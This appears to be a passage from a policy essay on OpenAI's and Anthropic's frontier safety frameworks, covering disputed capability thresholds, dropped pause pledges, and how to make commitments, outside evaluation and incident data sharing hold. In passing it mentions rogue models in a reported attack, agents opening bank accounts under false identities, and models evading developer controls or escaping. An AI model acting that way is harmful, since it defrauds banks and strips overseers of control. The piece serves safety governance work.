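OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, it classified Astra under the existing definition.

*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes three AI policy specialists who argued that OpenAI's models seemed to meet the Critical definition in the Hugging Face attack in July. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The definition mentions previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack qualified. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about whether the models met the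 definition.

In a similar dispute in February, critics said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required against a misaligned model. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not shown. In the 2025 framework, those words appear in the description of the risk, but the list of required safeguards has no such condition. Long-range autonomy is also a research category with no fixed threshold, so outsiders had no agreed way to check OpenAI's answer.

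### Anthropic's February 2026 policy

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause if it could not make its models acceptably safe. It said it did so because, if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the leading edge. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

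In the July 2026 version, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. A model counts as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automated research, so evidence that agents could pass identity checks would not trigger either promise. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

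Critics say competitive pressure is leading companies to fall short of their own standards, and that being open about this doesn't remove the danger. Whether Anthropic's argument succeeds depends on what a pause would achieve. If a rival's equally capable model stayed on sale, withdrawing Anthropic's might do little to stop agents from opening accounts.

Competition doesn't justify skipping small changes, such as recalculating a risk estimate, because a developer that makes them loses almost no ground to competitors. Developers would therefore probably make these changes if they had clearly promised to. They would be much less likely to keep a promise to withdraw a profitable model, particularly if competitors had made no similar promise.

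### Moved lines or corrected ones?

Some critics propose "retroactive" if-then commitments, in which developers act as if they had written their promises several years ago. In 2020, for example, a developer might have promised to pause if a model showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since appeared to behave this way, so these critics say developers should pause until AI safety researchers agree on a remedy and the companies have applied it. They think a developer should restrict a system that looks potentially dangerous, even if its behaviour doesn't strictly meet the old definition.

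A similar argument from February 2026 is that the industry has already crossed most of the lines people once proposed. Letting AI act independently online was once widely considered too dangerous, and companies now sell it as a product. When a model approaches a line, the company releases it while people argue about whether the result counts.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored so highly on most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out the next capability level. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five initially said this was likely or already possible. Anthropic questioned those five further and reported that each had misunderstood the threshold or become more doubtful. Critics objected that Anthropic had not questioned the other 11 in the same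 way.

The case shows that a company can lose its way of measuring a capability just when it needs it, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 could replicate itself. Retroactive commitments have a separate problem, because anyone writing one today already knows what models can do and can choose a threshold that models have already crossed.

Developers reply that their early thresholds were poor proxies for the danger. Anthropic's 2024 explanation has some support, because more than a year later the UK AI Security Institute still judged successful replication in real-world conditions unlikely. An automatic trigger based on short tasks might have forced expensive safeguards too early. But this doesn't explain why neither company had replaced the old threshold with a better one by mid-2026.

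A developer that drops a test because it measures a danger poorly should replace it with a better test of the same danger. If it doesn't, it may have dropped the test for convenience. The developer should also be able to say what result would have shown that the old threshold was sound. If it changes the threshold only after a model has reached it, outsiders have more reason to suspect that the result prompted the change.

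Repeatedly loosening thresholds is also evidence that developers are changing them for convenience, but its strength depends on how often honest corrections would loosen them too. Suppose honest corrections loosen a threshold half the time, and changes made for convenience do so 90 percent of the time. Five loosened thresholds would then be about 19 times as likely if the changes were made for convenience, since (0.9 / 0.5)^5 ≈ 19. But developers may have set their first thresholds low on purpose, as early warnings. If honest corrections therefore loosen them 80 percent of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.8, which is weak evidence.

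Anthropic has recently strengthened some commitments and loosened others. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July, it reworded its automated-research threshold so that a model would not cross it if overall AI progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to define. That reason is coherent, but this was the second revision of the definition in four months. An outsider would need Anthropic's estimates under both the old and new wording to judge whether the change was convenient.

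### What makes a promise hold

Disputes about OpenAI's framework show why a threshold needs exact wording before the test. "Six passes in 60 attempts at three named vendors" leaves less room for argument than "many hardened real-world critical systems". Even a numerical threshold needs rules for unclear cases, such as an account that a provider freezes an hour after opening. Before anyone commits to the wording, an evaluator could test it by asking five independent readers whether past incidents would count. The threshold isn't ready if they disagree about any of those incidents.

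Someone other than the developer should interpret the result. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits information readers need to assess the conclusions. The company also commissions a third-party compliance review about once a year, but that review covers procedure, not whether the company's safety judgements are right. A contract signed before the test could authorize an outside evaluator to publish its interpretation without the developer's approval.

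A public log makes changes harder to hide. Anthropic's changelog gives the date and reason for each revision since 2023, including those that critics dislike, so outsiders can trace what happened to the replication threshold. A log for identity tripwires should also record scheduled tests that nobody ran, because a developer could otherwise stop testing without changing its policy. It should also include readings below the threshold and requests for more time.

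OpenAI's new monitoring has the useful default of pausing an activity when staff are uncertain about it. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under the rule for Critical models, by contrast, the duty to halt begins only after OpenAI decides that a model has reached that level.

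Internal audits can catch failures that outsiders don't see. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, offers more than one recipient for these reports, and updates its board on them every quarter. It also shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, although before July 2026 it had promised to share them with all staff who had regular clearance. For an identity tripwire, auditors could pick a few past safety decisions and check whether the person responsible removed the identity step by the deadline.

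Evaluators need similar arrangements because several of the promised changes depend on their tests. An evaluator could lack staff or access to a model, or hesitate to run agents online after an incident like the UK AI Security Institute's in July 2026. A developer could pay for the tests in advance through an independent fund and guarantee access to the model. If the evaluator still missed its deadline, a second evaluator could take over, and the developer would keep treating the identity check as broken.

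### The data nobody can collect alone

Banks usually can't tell whether an agent opened a false account, and a developer that loses control of an agent may not know whether a bank later accepted the agent's application. Someone has to combine information from both to confirm a case.

| Who has the information | What they could share | What it would help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Identity vendors | Product version, settings and the result of each test attempt | Whether evaluators tested the check that banks use |
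| Banks and exchanges | Near misses, and accounts they later found to be false, by month of opening | How often the whole application process fails |
| Evaluators | Application records from their tests, in confidence | Whether providers have accepted similar applications |
| Developers | Times and details of accounts that an uncontrolled agent tried to open | Whether an agent was behind a suspicious account |

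Banks and vendors could share most of this as counts, without customers' names. Matching a developer's records with a particular account would require personal data, so a financial regulator or fraud-prevention body could do the matching confidentially and publish the number of confirmed cases. Vendors might fear that poor results would drive customers away, so they may be more willing to take part if the public sees only combined results and each vendor receives its own privately.

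Incident-reporting laws would supply only part of this information. Under OpenAI's governance framework, staff investigate an incident, decide whether California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or the EU's AI rules require a report, and send any required report to the authorities. These duties apply to OpenAI as an AI developer, so they don't require a bank to tell an evaluator about a suspicious account or require an identity vendor to disclose a failed check.

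A single false account might also fall below the level that developers have to report. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Its definition of loss of control covers a model evading its developer's controls, as well as autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Fraud isn't listed, so an agent that opened an account during an authorised task might not meet the definition, though it might if it had escaped first.

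Regulators could close some of this gap by requiring developers and evaluators to report any account that an agent obtained under a false identity, whether or not harm followed. The AI authority could then pass the details to the financial regulator, which could ask the bank to check its records. This would work only when someone has the agent's records. If an agent ran on stolen or openly published weights, its original developer might not know about it, and investigators would have to rely on banks, cloud providers and any machines they could seize.
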